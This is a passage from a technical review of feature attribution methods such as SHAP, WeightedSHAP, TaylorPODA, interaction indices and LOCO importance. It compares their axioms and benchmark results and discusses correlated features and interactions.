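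The proportional rule, which gives the device 4 points and the amount 2, can satisfy the three postulates in the same way. For this payment, it is equivalent to using shares of ⅔ and ⅓. A user who wants the device's score to be unaffected by the amount's own effect therefore needs a further requirement, such as that the shares stay fixed when the model changes, as SHAP's do.

### The claim that WeightedSHAP violates precision

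Tang and colleagues report that TaylorPODA is the only method they compare that satisfies the three postulates and adaptation. They mark WeightedSHAP as failing both precision and zero-discrepancy, but it does satisfy precision.

They write the WeightedSHAP score as a weighted sum of marginal contributions, with a weight w_S for each set S that feature i could join. Every marginal contribution includes the feature's independent effect once, so the score includes that effect multiplied by the sum of the weights. In their proof, this sum is "not limited". If the bank used a weight of 0.7 for each of the device's two marginal contributions, the device would score 0.7 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.9 points. This score would include 1.4 times the device's independent effect, which would violate precision.

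WeightedSHAP satisfies precision because its weights sum to one. Kwon and Zou require the weights for the set sizes to be nonnegative and to sum to one, and each weight is spread evenly over the sets of that size. The weights w_S therefore also sum to one, so the independent effect has a coefficient of exactly one. The claim that WeightedSHAP violates precision holds only for unnormalised weights, which Kwon and Zou's definition excludes. SHAP, which Tang and colleagues accept satisfies precision, is a weighted sum of the same form and satisfies it for the same reason.

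The verdict on zero-discrepancy is correct, but the reason is that the weights can differ between set sizes, not that their sum is unrestricted.

The earlier version of the paper contains the same mistake, and the revised version repeats it in both the comparison and the proof. The corrected comparison, for a fixed baseline, is:

| Method | Precision | Federation | Zero-discrepancy | Adaptation |
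|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | yes | yes | no | no |
| SHAP | yes | yes | yes | no |
| WeightedSHAP | yes | yes | no | yes |
| TaylorPODA | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All four methods satisfy the two postulates that concern isolation. TaylorPODA's scores also sum to the full change in output, unlike WeightedSHAP's, and its shares are adjustable, unlike SHAP's.

### Results on six datasets

Tang and colleagues tested TaylorPODA on six public datasets, each with six to nine features and 683 to 20,640 rows. Three were classification tasks (breast tumours, rice varieties and Titanic survival) and three were regression tasks (abalone age, California house prices and concrete strength). The researchers trained a neural network on 80% of each dataset and explained its predictions for 100 of the remaining cases. The main experiments used networks with smooth activation functions because a Taylor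 expansion requires derivatives.

The table gives the average AUP, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Lower is better.

| Dataset | SHAP | WeightedSHAP | TaylorPODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.874 (0.792–0.956) | 0.519 (0.483–0.555) | 0.601 (0.530–0.673) |
| Rice | 0.668 (0.574–0.763) | 0.470 (0.408–0.531) | 0.493 (0.427–0.559) |
| Titanic | 0.516 (0.461–0.571) | 0.392 (0.345–0.439) | 0.444 (0.392–0.496) |
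| Abalone | 0.161 (0.143–0.178) | 0.104 (0.090–0.117) | 0.092 (0.081–0.103) |
| California | 0.186 (0.162–0.210) | 0.133 (0.114–0.153) | 0.154 (0.132–0.176) |
| Concrete | 0.274 (0.251–0.296) | 0.226 (0.204–0.248) | 0.221 (0.199–0.244) |

WeightedSHAP has the lower average on four datasets and TaylorPODA on two. Their intervals overlap on all six, so the table doesn't establish a winner on any dataset. Both methods explained the same 100 cases, so comparing them case by case would be more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals.

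Two other measures, inclusion AUC and inclusion MSE, also involve revealing the features in ranked order. Inclusion AUC is for the classification tasks, and higher values are better. Inclusion MSE, shown here in hundredths, is for the regression tasks, and lower values are better.

| Dataset | Measure | SHAP | WeightedSHAP | TaylorPODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | inclusion AUC | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.991 |
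| Rice | inclusion AUC | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Titanic | inclusion AUC | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| Abalone | inclusion MSE | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| California | inclusion MSE | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.108 |
| Concrete | inclusion MSE | 0.253 | 0.197 | 0.193 |

The classification results are too close to separate the methods. Even occlusion scored 0.996 on the cancer data, ahead of TaylorPODA. On the regression tasks, the three methods rank in the same order as for AUP.

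Tang and colleagues repeated the experiments with ReLU networks and with XGBoost, a widely used type of boosted decision trees. With ReLU networks, WeightedSHAP again had the lower average AUP on four datasets and TaylorPODA on two. With XGBoost, WeightedSHAP had the lower average on all six, though the difference on the abalone data was only 0.0003. Across the three types of model, WeightedSHAP had the lower average in fourteen comparisons and TaylorPODA in four. On the Titanic data, the intervals didn't overlap for either ReLU networks (0.322 against 0.404) or XGBoost (0.541 against 0.755). Occlusion, which requires much less computation, also beat TaylorPODA in three of the eighteen comparisons.

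TaylorPODA had a lower average AUP than SHAP in all eighteen. This wasn't guaranteed, because TaylorPODA doesn't include SHAP among its candidates, whereas WeightedSHAP does. But TaylorPODA keeps the best of 16 candidates for each input, while SHAP produces one ranking, so some of the improvement would probably appear with any search of that size. To find out how much the postulates contribute, one could run the same search with shares that don't sum to one, or with random rankings.

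The number of candidates may also have favoured TaylorPODA slightly. Tang and colleagues chose 16 to match what they took to be WeightedSHAP's default, but Kwon and Zou list 13.

The best argument for TaylorPODA from these results is that its scores sum to the prediction while its AUP is only modestly worse than WeightedSHAP's. On the four datasets in the main experiment where WeightedSHAP did better, TaylorPODA achieved between 58% and 88% of WeightedSHAP's improvement over SHAP. Tang and colleagues also measured the gap between the summed scores and the prediction, and found none for SHAP or TaylorPODA. The algebra already guarantees this result, so the measurement confirms that their program follows the formula. TaylorPODA is a reasonable choice for someone with fewer than ten features who wants both a SHAP-style chart and a low AUP.

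### The removal rule in the experiments

The experiments don't test the postulates quite as Tang and colleagues state them. Their theory assumes a fixed baseline, but in the experiments they computed v(S) with a function from the WeightedSHAP software, where Kwon and Zou use the conditional average, estimated with a second neural network. Smooth activation functions therefore weren't enough to make the theory apply, because dividends equal Taylor terms around a baseline only when that baseline replaces the absent features.

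TaylorPODA's formula works with any value function, and each feature's score still includes that feature's own dividend in full. But under the conditional average, that dividend can contain another feature's Taylor independent effect. With the same payment frequencies as before, the dividends are 3.45 for the device, 1.7 for the amount and 0.3 for the pair. If the device gets 0.8 of the pair's dividend and the amount gets 0.2, their scores are 3.69 and 1.76, compared with 4.4 and 1.6 under the fixed baseline.

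Some of the device's 3.69 points come from the model's x2 term, which involves only the amount. Learning that the device is new raises the expected value of x2 from 0.2 to 0.5, which adds 0.3 points to the device's dividend. The pair's dividend contains −0.3 points from the same term. TaylorPODA assigns 0.8 of that to the device, which leaves 0.06 points in the device's score. SHAP's equal shares would leave 0.15. The amounts are small here, but precision in the Taylor sense requires them to be zero. TaylorPODA could meet that requirement only by assigning the whole interaction to the device, which its rules do not allow.

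## The case for reporting interactions separately

Every method so far produces a chart with one bar per feature. For the bank's payment, such a chart can show either the independent effects, 2 and 1, or SHAP's shares of the full 6 points, 3.5 and 2.5. Some researchers add a third bar for the interaction, giving 2 points for the new device, 1 for the large amount and 3 for the two together. Each single-feature score then shows only that feature's independent effect, and the three scores add up to the prediction.

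In some fields, the interaction between features is what people most want to know. Sarpong and Commey point out that joint effects are central in work on proteins, drug combinations and language. A doctor who asks whether two drugs are dangerous together learns little from a chart that assigns half of the danger to each. The doctor could tell from Shapley residuals that the chart leaves something out, but a separate interaction term would also show which two drugs are involved.

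### Functional ANOVA with independent inputs

Statisticians were splitting functions this way decades before SHAP. Functional ANOVA, short for functional analysis of variance, writes a model as a constant plus a term for each feature, each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f_0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

To find a term, average the model over all the features outside it, then subtract the terms for every smaller group inside it, including the constant. Suppose that one payment in ten comes from a new device, one in five is large, and the two are independent. The bank's model then splits as follows for a large payment from a new device:

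- constant: 0.46, the average output
- new device: 2.8 − 0.46 = 2.34
- large amount: 1.5 − 0.46 = 1.04
- both together: 6 − 0.46 − 2.34 − 1.04 = 2.16

With independent inputs, the terms are uncorrelated across the data, so their variances add up to the variance of the model's output. Here the variances are about 0.61, 0.27 and 0.13. The interaction accounts for only 13% of the variation across payments, because few payments are both large and from a new device. But it accounts for 39% of the points by which this payment's score exceeds the average.

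Fumagalli and colleagues prove that each ANOVA term, evaluated at the input, equals the dividend of the same group of features. SHAP splits each dividend equally among the features in its group, so it splits each ANOVA term equally too, as Herren, Hahn and Alcantara show in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022). The bank's scores are 2.34 + 1.08 = 3.42 and 1.04 + 1.08 = 2.12. Herren and colleagues add that the dividends are ANOVA terms in this sense only if one computes the averages as though the features were independent. When the features are dependent, the terms can overlap.

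### Where interaction indices put the larger groups

A full list of effects has one term for every group of features, so it soon becomes too long to use. Interaction indices include only groups up to a chosen size, called the order of the explanation, and have to assign the effects of larger groups to the terms that remain.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep those effects out of the single-feature terms. At order 2, a feature's own term is exactly v({i}) − v(empty set), its independent effect. For a pair, the method puts the features in random order and takes the set T of features that precede both members. It then computes

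v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

and averages over all orderings. The result is the pair's own dividend plus an equal share of every larger interaction that includes the pair. A three-way interaction contains three pairs, so each gets a third of it. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that theirs is the only index that meets versions of Shapley's four axioms plus an axiom called interaction distribution. That axiom bars an interaction from the terms of smaller groups, except groups of the largest size the explanation allows.

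The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, also add up to the prediction but treat the single-feature terms differently. At order 2, they take the pair terms from an older index, which gives each pair half of a three-way interaction. The three halves come to one and a half times the interaction, and the single-feature terms absorb the excess:

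n-Shapley term of i = H({i}) + Σ (1/|S| − ½) × H(S), over all sets S of three or more features that include i.

The study room, where the book adds 3 points alone and all three objects add another 2 together, shows the difference.

| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | no term | no term |
| n-Shapley, order 2 | 2⅔ | −⅓ | −⅓ | 1 | no term |
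| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | ⅔ | no term |
| all dividends | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The n-Shapley term makes the desk look harmful, although adding the desk never lowers the output. The contrast is sharper for an alarm that sounds when at least two of three sensors fire. If all three fire, the Shapley–Taylor index gives 0 to each sensor and ⅓ to each pair. The n-Shapley values of order 2 give ⅓ to each sensor and 0 to each pair. This wrongly suggests that the sensors work independently, since no sensor can set off the alarm alone.

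At order 2, the Shapley–Taylor index is clearly the better of the two at isolating independent effects. However, its pair terms have the same problem as SHAP's scores. The desk and the lamp get ⅔ as a pair, even though they produce nothing without the book. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a higher order reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer. When the order equals the number of features, both methods return the dividends.

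In experiments from 2019, scores for pairs of features captured effects that single-feature scores miss. In a film review saying that whodunit fans "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation equalled 0.778 of the total change in the sentiment score. In a model that answers questions about a passage, the pair scores showed which question words the model had matched to which words in the passage.

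### Additive models as a test of SHAP

A model with no interactions, which statisticians call a generalised additive model, doesn't need separate reporting of interactions. Its output is a sum of curves, one per feature, which a user can plot. Higher-order versions also allow terms for pairs or larger groups of features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has interactions of at most n features, n-Shapley values and the Shapley–Taylor index of order n recover its terms exactly under the marginal average. SHAP is the case n = 1, so it recovers the curves of an additive model exactly, whatever their shape.

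Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, use this link to check whether SHAP can be trusted. They train an additive model on the same data as the original model. If it matches the original's accuracy or can reproduce its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy in that case. If it does neither, either the additive model needs better training or SHAP is leaving out too much. They ran the comparison on bicycle rentals, tree cover and photographs of birds.

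| Task | Original model | Additive model | Additive model with some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (error, lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree cover (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Birds, 200 species (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Birds, 37 families (accuracy) | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

SHAP fails the check on all the tasks. On the bicycle task, an important reason is that the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. On the two tabular tasks, a model with a few interactions did slightly better than the original model, so a user could replace the original with the simpler model and read its terms directly. On the bird task, even including interactions within blocks of nine image patches left a gap of 15 points or more.

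Failing the check is useful evidence that a model relies on interactions, but a model can pass the accuracy version and still contain many of them. Bordt and von Luxburg measured interactions in several classifiers and found a great deal of interaction in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking at the most similar known cases. This classifier also tended to be less accurate than an additive model, so it would pass the accuracy version even though SHAP would combine its many interactions into single scores. Testing whether the additive model can reproduce the original model's predictions avoids this mistake.

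Correlation between features is another gap, because Enouen and Liu use the conditional average. The model x1 + 3x2, from the discussion of Shapley residuals, is additive and passes either version, but correlation still changes its SHAP scores. Enouen and Liu's theorems allow for this, since some additive models still have interaction terms under the conditional average when features are correlated.

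### Interaction terms that leak into individual ones

Even when a method gives interactions their own terms, the remaining terms can still include part of those interactions. One way to find interactions is to apply an attribution method to its own output. SHAP gives the bank's device a score of 2x1 + 1.5x1x2, which depends on both features. Applying SHAP to that score gives 2.75 to the device and 0.75 to the amount. Applying it to the amount's score gives 1.75 to the amount and 0.75 to the device. The supposed individual effects are then 2.75 and 1.75 instead of 2 and 1, and together they contain half of the interaction.

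In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) trace this leakage of interactions into individual effects to letting both features vary at once. Their example is the function x1 + x1x2², in which x2 has no effect on its own. Applying SHAP twice still gives x2 an individual effect equal to a quarter of the interaction term, x1x2². Integrated Hessians, which apply Integrated Gradients twice, give it an effect of four ninths of that term.

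Baniecki and colleagues' remedy is to keep the feature under study present and measure how the other features change its score. The device's SHAP score is 2 when only the device is present and 3.5 when the amount is present too, so the device's individual effect is 2 and the amount's influence on its score is 1.5. With more features, a second Shapley calculation divides the change among the other features. Baniecki and colleagues call the results meta-attributions, and prove that those built on SHAP agree with the Shapley–Taylor index of order 2. The single-feature terms are identical, and two features' influences on each other's scores add up to the pair's term, which here is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.

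Unlike the older index, the procedure works with any attribution method, including those that use a network's gradients or attention. Two features can then influence each other's scores by different amounts. Under Integrated Gradients, x2 contributes a third of the interaction to the score of x1, while x1 contributes two thirds to the score of x2. The terms still add up to the original score, so a reader can start with an ordinary chart and break down one bar at a time.

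### Oh's four inputs and six labels

An interaction value gives a size and a sign. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, argues that users also need to know what the other features do to a feature's effect. For each feature, Oh's method compares the case x with a row z of background data by running the model on four inputs:

1. the case x itself
2. x with the feature's value taken from z
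3. z with the feature's value taken from x
4. the background row z itself

The in-context effect is the output for input 1 minus the output for input 2. The standalone effect is the output for input 3 minus the output for input 4. The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. For the effect of the remaining features, Oh subtracts the output for input 4 from the output for input 2. Each effect is averaged over 100 or 200 background rows.

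With the single background row (0,0), the device's standalone effect is its independent effect of 2, its in-context effect is its occlusion score of 5, and the difference is the interaction of 3. The amount's interaction effect is also 3, because each feature's figure includes every interaction it takes part in. Adding these figures across features therefore doesn't recover the prediction.

What is new is a set of six labels, which Oh assigns by applying these rules in order:

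| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | both effects are negligible | a feature the model ignores |
| standalone | the two effects are about equal | any feature of an additive model |
| reversed | the two effects have opposite signs | "but" in the film review discussed earlier |
| amplified | the in-context effect is larger | a new device with a large amount |
| redundant | the in-context effect is smaller, and the other features alone supply at least half of the loss | either sensor when one would set off the alarm |
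| gated | the in-context effect is smaller, and the other features do not make up for it | a feature whose partner condition is not met |

Redundant and gated features are the hardest to separate. For example, two readings might each be high half of the time. They are redundant when an alarm sounds if either reading is high, and both happen to be high. The second reading gates the first when the alarm sounds only if both are high, and only the first is high.

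| For the first reading | Either is enough, both high | Both needed, only the first high |
|---|---|---|
| standalone effect | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| in-context effect | 0 | 0 |
| interaction effect | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| SHAP score | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| effect of the other reading | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| label | redundant | gated |

In the first alarm, the other reading has the same effect as the first reading, while in the second alarm it prevents the first reading from having any effect. The effect of the other reading distinguishes these two cases, but the first reading's SHAP score and interaction value do not.

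The labels depend on the background data, though. A new device on a payment of ordinary size is labeled standalone against the baseline (0,0), since it adds 2 points either way. The same device is labeled gated against the independent payments used for the ANOVA terms, because some of those payments are large and the device would add more points there. A feature's interactions can also cancel each other. In the model x1 + x2 + x3 + 2x1x2 − 2x2x3, with all features at 1 and a baseline of zero, x2 is labeled standalone although it interacts with both other features. Oh's separate calculation for pairs would find both interactions.

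### What Oh's experiments found

Oh trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on data from known functions, which determined the correct labels. When Oh mapped a feature's own value and its pair interaction value to labels, accuracy was 0 on redundant and gated cases because the mapping had no rule for choosing between the two. Oh's method correctly identified 74% of redundant cases, 76% of gated cases, and 86% to 88% of all cases.

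However, other methods can supply the same information. When Oh applied the labelling rules to Shapley interaction values and the total attribution of all other features, overall accuracy was 88% to 91%. The improvement comes from the labelling rules and the effect of the other features, and does not require the four inputs.

Oh tested on real data whether nearly equal SHAP scores can have different interaction labels. The comparison covered random forests on four datasets and included only active features with stable labels. Two scores counted as nearly equal if they came from the same dataset, had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Depending on the dataset, between 45% and 57% of such pairs had different labels. For example, alcohol had SHAP scores of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines, but its effect was standalone in one and amplified by the other features in the other. A classifier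 that predicted the label from the SHAP score alone was right 37% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would be right 47% of the time.

The clearest case is a model of medical insurance charges. Smoking had a standalone effect of about $18,800 for smokers, averaged over people of all weights. Its interaction effect changed sign at a body-mass index of 30, averaging +$7,198 for smokers at or above 30 and −$8,804 for those below. Together, the two effects added roughly $26,000 to the predicted charges of the heavier smokers and $10,000 to those of the others. Reporting only the standalone effect would hide this difference. The averages come from a sample of 50 people, with only seven smokers in the heavier group.

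Oh's method was slightly worse than dedicated indices at finding which features interact. On trained models, 86% to 91% of its top-ranked pairs were correct, compared with 91% to 95% for the indices. It was also 1.4 to 15 times slower than a common sampling version of SHAP. An index is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to find interacting pairs.

### The cost of a longer explanation

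The number of terms grows quickly with the number of features.

| Features | One score each | Singles and pairs | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 36 | 255 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | about 10^15 |

Searching for interactions among only some of the features reduces computing time but may miss some interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues first select a few influential features with a faster method and study interactions only among those. Oh ranks features by how strongly they interact with all the others and examines pairs among the top 12. With 50 features, this took 4 seconds instead of 41 and found as many of the pairs that truly interact.

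Herren and colleagues describe a search that adds ANOVA terms, starting with the smallest groups of features, until they explain a chosen share of the model's variance. Such a search can stop too early. In the bank's model, the two single-feature terms already explain 87% of the variance, so a search with a target of 85% would stop before it reached the interaction, and the explanation of the large payment from a new device would leave out 2.16 points.

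Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard patterns, whose only effect is a single interaction among all the features. With three features, they could estimate the interaction precisely. With seven, they could detect it but not estimate it precisely, even with a million samples. When they used too few samples, the estimates showed false effects for smaller groups of features. A long list of terms can therefore include an independent effect that doesn't exist.

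210 terms are too many for readers to take in on one chart, and the bank's analyst has many payments to review. Meta-attributions keep the first view short by letting the analyst open one bar at a time. Oh's labels add only one word per feature, but they don't identify the other feature responsible. Oh did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether people who see "gated" beside a bar make better decisions than people who see only the bar.

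## Whether an independent effect can be defined apart from the other features

Reporting the interaction separately gives the bank's large amount a score of 1, its independent effect. That number still depends on the device. With a general baseline (b1, b2) in place of (0,0), the independent effect of x2 is

f(b1, x2) − f(b1, b2) = (1 + 3b1)(x2 − b2).

In the formula, the large amount's independent effect depends on b1, the device's reference value. If the bank compared the payment with an ordinary payment from a new device, b1 would be 1 and the effect would be 4 points. The effect can also be negative. Suppose x1 is a continuous rating of how unfamiliar the device is, with 0 for an average device and −1 for an especially trusted one. With b1 = −1, the same large amount has an independent effect of −2 points. The table shows the amount's scores for the input (1,1) when b2 is 0.

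| Device's reference value b1 | First marginal contribution | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Even a score that strictly isolates the amount therefore depends on a choice about the device. Occlusion makes this choice too, by keeping the device at its actual value. For a large payment from a familiar device (x1 = 0), the amount's occlusion score would be 1.

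Averaging over past payments doesn't remove the dependence either. Fumagalli and colleagues work out the independent effects for a model with a product term. Under the marginal average, the other feature's mean replaces its reference value, with a correction if the two features are correlated. Suppose the device and the amount are independent and one payment in five is large. For the same model and payment, the large amount's independent effect is 1.04 points if one payment in ten comes from a new device, and 2 points if half do.

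The dependence disappears if the model has no interactions. When f is a function of x1 plus a function of x2, changing b2 to x2 has the same effect for every b1. Conversely, if the effect of x2 is the same for every b1, the two features don't interact. So a feature has an independent effect only when it doesn't interact with the others, and with a fixed baseline those are the cases in which occlusion, SHAP and WeightedSHAP already agree.

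An independent effect can still be useful when it is relative to a reference. Height above sea level is also relative, and people use it without trouble because they know the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi count the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. For example, a bank that refuses someone a loan can choose a baseline that matches the applicant's age, so that the scores cover only things the applicant could change. Sundararajan and Najmi admit that users then have to pick a baseline and keep its influence in mind, and that sometimes no single baseline is compelling. An analyst reading the bank's chart therefore needs to see the reference values of all the features, including those whose bars are not in question.

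### Correlated features that the model ignores

Correlation between features causes a different difficulty, even in a model with a single term. For example, the model f = x1 ignores a second feature, x2. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1.

Under the conditional average, v({2}) is the expected value of x1 given that x2 equals 1, which is 0.6. The values v({1}) and v({1,2}) are both 1, and v(empty set) is 0. The scores are then:

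| Rule, with the conditional average | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| First marginal contribution | 1 | 0.6 |
| SHAP | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.4 | 0 |

The first marginal contribution is supposed to be the feature's independent effect, yet it gives the unused feature, x2, the most credit of the three. Occlusion gives x2 the expected zero, but it also lowers x1's score to 0.4, even though x1 alone determines the output.

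The scores also depend on values that the model doesn't use. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* includes an exact formula for conditional SHAP scores in linear models with normally distributed inputs, and each score depends on the values of all the correlated features. In this example, the score of x1 is x1 − 0.3x2. If x2 were −1 instead of 1, the score of x1 would rise from 0.7 to 1.3, but the prediction would still be 1.

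With the marginal average, x2 gets zero and x1 gets 1 under all three rules. However, this average can run the model on unrealistic inputs, which is harmless when the model ignores x2 but can matter a great deal otherwise. Suppose x2 is always equal to x1 and the model computes 101x1 − 100x2. This model gives the same output as f = x1 on every input that can occur. For the input (1,1), marginal SHAP gives x1 a score of 101 and x2 a score of −100, while conditional SHAP gives each of them ½. The marginal scores describe how the model would respond to impossible inputs in which x1 and x2 differ.

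### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the conditional average is the wrong choice. They distinguish a real-world feature, such as a customer's actual age, from the number entered into the program. The numbers entered cause the program's output, whatever the causal relations among the real-world features. To find the effect of one number, we can imagine setting it by hand while the others vary as they usually do. Setting x2 to 1 in this way doesn't change the distribution of x1, so the right average over x1 is the marginal one.

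Janzing and colleagues therefore think that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP incorrectly, but that their marginal approximation is correct. On this view, researchers who try to estimate the conditional average more accurately are making SHAP worse. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs x1, where x2 is a copy of x1 and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives x2 a score of ¼, even though the model doesn't use it.

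Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the marginal and the conditional average depends on the purpose. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model did, so the scores should be true to the model, which calls for the marginal average. A biologist who trains a model to find genes involved in a disease cares little about that particular model, since another might predict equally well from a different set of correlated genes. The biologist's scores should be true to the data, which calls for the conditional average.

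In the first of two tests in a 2020 paper, researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from a lending website. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal score and by conditional score, then set up to ten of the top features to their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. However, in a linear model a feature's marginal score is the change in output when the feature moves from its average value to its actual value, so this test measures the same thing as the score.

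In a more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by their average conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. But marginal scores also did better when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours. Conditional scores did better in this test because they spread credit among correlated genes, which can also be done by changing the model.

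In another example, a model predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body-mass index is not an input, but it gets credit under the conditional average because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a sensitive attribute through other features. But Sundararajan and Najmi warn that fairness reviewers might wrongly conclude that the model uses a feature it doesn't.

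Practice in 2026 is still divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard. But according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use the marginal average by default. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional average for risk management, because marginal averaging can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features, as it did for the model 101x1 − 100x2. The fraud analysts in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a third variant clearest. This variant draws each absent feature separately, so it also breaks the links among the absent features and creates more impossible cases.

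Zero, not 0.3, is the right score for x2 if the question is how the model uses x2, but zero is wrong if the question is what someone can infer about the output from the value of x2. "Independent effect on a prediction" fits the first question better, so the marginal average or a fixed baseline is the more natural choice for isolating a feature's effect. With either choice, the score still depends on the other features' reference values when features interact.

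### Importance across a population

Statisticians have tried to write freedom from correlation into an axiom. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, study measures of how much a feature matters for predicting an outcome across a whole population. One of these is LOCO, short for Leave Out COvariates, where "covariate" is another word for feature. Let μ(X) be the best prediction of the outcome from all the features, and μ₋ⱼ(X) the best prediction without feature j. Then

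LOCO of j = average of [μ(X) − μ₋ⱼ(X)]².

One measure of a feature's importance is how much the average squared error grows when we drop the feature and fit the best model to the rest. Shapley's formula can also divide the predictive power of all the features among them. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents these two measures alongside a third, the improvement from predicting with one feature alone instead of a constant.

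Suppose the outcome is x1 plus random noise, with the same two correlated features as before. The population measures then differ from the scores for the single input (1,1), although both use the conditional average.

| How the feature enters | One prediction: x1, x2 | Population: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| alone | 1, 0.6 | 1, 0.36 |
| averaged by Shapley's formula | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| last | 0.4, 0 | 0.64, 0 |

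The population measures have no sign and don't describe individual cases. The 0.64 for x1 is the average of (x1 − 0.6x2)², the square of its occlusion score. For the input (0.6, 1) that score is zero, although x1 matters across the population. An argument about LOCO therefore applies to a bank's chart for one payment only by analogy, but correlation poses the same kind of problem for both.

LOCO gives x1 less credit the more closely x2 resembles it. At a correlation of 0.99, its LOCO value is about 0.02, even though the outcome still rises by 1 whenever x1 rises by 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion. They propose three axioms for measures of importance:

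- Functional dependence: a feature's importance is zero if and only if μ doesn't depend on the feature.
- Correlation-free: importance may depend on how the outcome responds to the features, on the feature's own distribution, and on the joint distribution of the other features. It may not depend on how the feature is related to the others.
- Linear agreement: in a linear model, a feature's importance is the square of its coefficient.

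LOCO fails the correlation-free axiom because its value for x1 falls from 1 when the features are independent to 0.64 when their correlation is 0.6. The Shapley measure also fails this axiom, since its value for x1 falls from 1 to 0.82, and it fails functional dependence because it gives x2 a value of 0.18. Verdinelli and Wasserman use such cases to reject the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated features, since sharing credit among those features is not the same as removing the influence of correlation.

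The proposed remedy is to divide LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. For x1, this gives 0.64/0.64 = 1, the square of its coefficient. This normalised LOCO satisfies linear agreement, but it is not correlation-free in general. If the outcome depended on x1² instead of x1, the normalised value would be 2 for independent features and 2.72 at a correlation of 0.6. If x2 were a perfect copy of x1, the calculation would divide zero by zero.

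A second version, decorrelated LOCO, does meet all three axioms. It is the value LOCO would take if the feature kept its own distribution but were independent of the others. Estimating it requires predictions for combinations of features that rarely or never occur in the data, a weakness it shares with the marginal average. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's 2023 simulations, a second feature was roughly three times the square of the first, so most combinations of the two never appeared, and the estimate of decorrelated LOCO was far too low. They call the correction for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend normalised LOCO as the simplest and most reliable option.

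Their axiom also leaves the effect of interactions in place, because a feature's correlation-free importance can still depend on how the other features are distributed. If the bank's device and amount are independent, the decorrelated importance of the amount is the average of (1 + 3x1)². This is 2.5 if one payment in ten comes from a new device and 8.5 if half do.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, question whether importance should be unaffected by correlation between features. A model of house prices might use the number of rooms and the floor area, which provide largely the same information, along with the neighbourhood, which adds something new. A user who wants to know what each feature contributes uniquely would want lower values for rooms and area, and would therefore find the effect of correlation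 informative rather than distorting.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead propose a single minimal axiom, under which a feature has zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once we know all the other features. In the example, x2 should get zero and x1 should not. LOCO meets this requirement, but the Shapley measure with the conditional average doesn't. In their simulation of this case, with the same correlation of 0.6 and 10,000 cases per run, the Shapley measure gave x2 clearly nonzero importance. The version with the marginal average meets the requirement because the best possible predictor doesn't use x2.

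This axiom is easier to defend than the correlation-free one because it determines only which features get zero. The size of the other values can depend on the user's purpose. The axiom also assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, so it doesn't cover duplicate columns.

### Suppressor variables

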